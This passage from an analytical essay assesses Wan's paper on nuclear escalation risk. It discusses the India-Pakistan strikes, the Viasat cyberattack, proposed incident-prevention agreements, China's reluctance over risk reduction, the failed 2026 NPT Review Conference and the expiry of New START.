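Wan's paper leaves out a more direct nuclear danger in the conflict. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian cruise missile heading for the Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead.

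This is a politician's account rather than a measurement. A short warning is dangerous mainly if a government feels it must act on it. One missile could not have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal of about 170 warheads, so its leaders could wait to see what kind of warhead it carried. Waiting would have been much harder with dozens of missiles in the air and leaders who believed they were aimed at the nuclear force. Conventional missiles and bases with two roles were enough to create this problem without AI.

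The Viasat case has the weakest nuclear connection. On 24 February 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion began, a cyberattack cut off users of the company's KA-SAT satellite network, probably to disrupt the Ukrainian military's communications. (Wan's paper misdates both to 22 February.) The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States attributed the attack to Russia. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the attack did not threaten anyone's nuclear command. Wan uses the case to suggest what might happen if a similar attack disabled a satellite that a nuclear-armed state relied on for missile warnings.

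None of these three events led to nuclear use, but this is weak evidence that they were safe. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, an appalling risk, there would still have been about a 73% chance that all three stayed non-nuclear. The outcome doesn't support Wan's argument either, since it would be even less surprising if the true risk had been one in ten thousand.

Governments' actions during the crises are more informative, and most of them count against the gloomier reading. Russian officials did not take up the bloggers' demands, and India and Pakistan, according to Kristensen and Korda, took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Leaders seem to have understood where the nuclear threshold was, even without the common rules that Wan wants. He could reply that Moscow happened to draw the right conclusion about Western involvement, and that another government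 might not. The cases can't settle that, but they show that an attack on nuclear-capable forces need not set off a nuclear response.

### Wan's proposals and the Chinese objection

Wan makes five proposals for the near term. He wants nuclear-armed states to state what they mean by strategic stability and what they think threatens it. They can begin by asking their own ministries, companies and allies. He objects to strategy papers calling escalation "unpredictable", because this lets governments avoid examining how their own doctrines and weapons contribute to it.

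He also proposes that states map how a conflict might escalate, for instance by comparing views on which acts in space they would find most provocative. He would include states without nuclear weapons and start with war games and joint exercises among friendly governments. These are easier to arrange than talks with an adversary but do less about the main problem, which is that adversaries misread each other. Russia might well see a NATO exercise on escalation in space as a rehearsal for conflict.

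The most concrete proposal is to update existing agreements on military conduct. After collisions and near misses at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their warships would keep clear of each other, avoid mock attacks and warn of dangerous manoeuvres. The two navies met regularly to review incidents. In 1989 the two countries signed a broader Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which covered accidental border crossings, harmful uses of lasers, interference in areas of special caution, and interference with command and control networks that could cause injury or damage.

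Wan suggests building on talks that Russia and the United States began in 2021 about putting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) off limits to cyber operations. He also points to Norway and Russia, which in 2021 updated their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles, when relations were already poor.

These precedents have limits. A captain can see whether another ship is keeping its distance, but a state may not know who is inside its networks, because spies try to stay hidden. The 1989 agreement also applied to peacetime conduct, whereas Ukraine attacked the bombers deliberately during a war. It did so because they were firing missiles at its cities, and no rule about careful conduct would have stopped it. A reliable channel for Washington to tell Moscow that it had played no part in the attack might have been useful.

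Wan also wants regional forums to connect their separate work on cyber incidents and maritime security, and to discuss how the two interact in a crisis. At the global level, he wants governments to follow new technology more systematically and to involve the companies that make it. One such company, SpaceX, has directly affected military operations in Ukraine.

All of this assumes that the nuclear powers want to reduce risk. R. Wu argued in *Lawfare* in September 2025 that China sees little benefit in doing so. Wan cites the article when he mentions the obstacles between China and the United States, but he does not address its argument. This is a serious problem because a government can benefit from risk. If fear of nuclear war makes Washington more cautious about fighting over Taiwan, a measure that reduces the fear may also reduce the caution. Beijing would then be giving up an advantage,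 and an invitation to discuss shared thresholds would not be enough to persuade it.

China's public position in 2026 was consistent with Wu's view. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) quotes the Chinese disarmament chief as saying that China had "no interest" in the multilateral stability talks the United States had proposed. He described them as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. SIPRI estimates that Russia has the largest arsenal. But Chinese experts are willing to discuss parts of the subject. In February 2026 SIPRI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association held a closed workshop in Beijing on space and strategic stability, which covered measures to reduce risk. Talks between experts don't commit any government, but they may show which measures Beijing would find easiest to accept.

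### The Review Conference and the end of New START

Risk reduction has had wide support within the NPT for years. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-armed states that Sweden brought together in 2019, submitted "a nuclear risk reduction package" to the 2022 review conference. The conference failed to adopt a final document, which required consensus, because Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying at Zaporizhzhia. The 2015 conference had also failed to adopt one, because of a dispute over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Wan describes the support for risk reduction as real but "in the abstract", with little action behind it.

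He also complains that the NPT is "lagging" on technology, even though new weapons are already changing national doctrines. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, each have a scientific advisory board. In the Global Challenges Foundation chapter, he suggests a subsidiary body in the NPT review process to assess new technology regularly. He also called the prospects for a constructive meeting "bleak" in that chapter, but a month later, in January, he called the coming conference a pivotal opportunity to begin work on multidomain risk.

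The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to the delegates because he knew it lacked consensus. The immediate dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping a criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

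By then most of the language on AI and related technologies had already been cut. The first draft referred to human control over nuclear weapons, the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, and interference in command and control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The final draft had none of these references. It offered discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, along with better crisis communications and voluntary measures against miscalculation. Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference would have said almost nothing specific about Wan's subject.

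In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, published in June, Wan (2026) does not think the dispute over Iran explains the conference's failure. He calls the draft "already modest in scope" and says that adopting it would not have dealt with the underlying problems. He still considers the failure damaging, because the preceding years of talks had made some progress on transparency and risk reduction, and many states had shown interest in the risks from AI. He fears that if nothing changes, the treaty may become irrelevant even if no state withdraws.

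Wan sees one hopeful sign in the five recognized nuclear powers dealing with each other directly at the conference. But Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their resistance to disarmament, along with the war with Iran. The five can evidently still cooperate, but here they did so to avoid obligations rather than to reduce risk.

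New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired that February. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to exchange data, though Russia had stopped taking part in 2023. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States rejected the offer. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent. It could load its bombers within hours or days, but its submarines would take months and its land-based missiles years. So far Russia has indicated that it will stay within the old limits.

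SIPRI's latest figures, by Kristensen and Korda rather than Wan, show military stockpiles growing while the world total of nuclear warheads falls. Of the 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, some 130 more than a year earlier. About 4,012 were deployed, around 100 more than a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from new information about Russia rather than new weapons, so a single year's change does not prove an arms race. The upward trend is clearer in China, which went from around 600 warheads to 620, and in French and British plans for larger stockpiles. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and they are doing so more slowly than before.

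Wan's advice after the conference is close to what he proposed in January. He wants the nuclear powers to rebuild some trust, and other states to work on risk reduction in their own regions without waiting for the nuclear powers to act. He singles out the Nordic countries, which are investing heavily in advanced conventional weapons and could study how those weapons might affect Russian nuclear forces. In October 2026 he took part in a workshop on the growing interest in nuclear deterrence among states without nuclear weapons, including Germany, Poland and Ukraine (SIPRI, 2026). There are few early opportunities to pursue his ideas through the NPT, since its parties will not hold their next preparatory meeting until 2028 or their next review conference until 2031.
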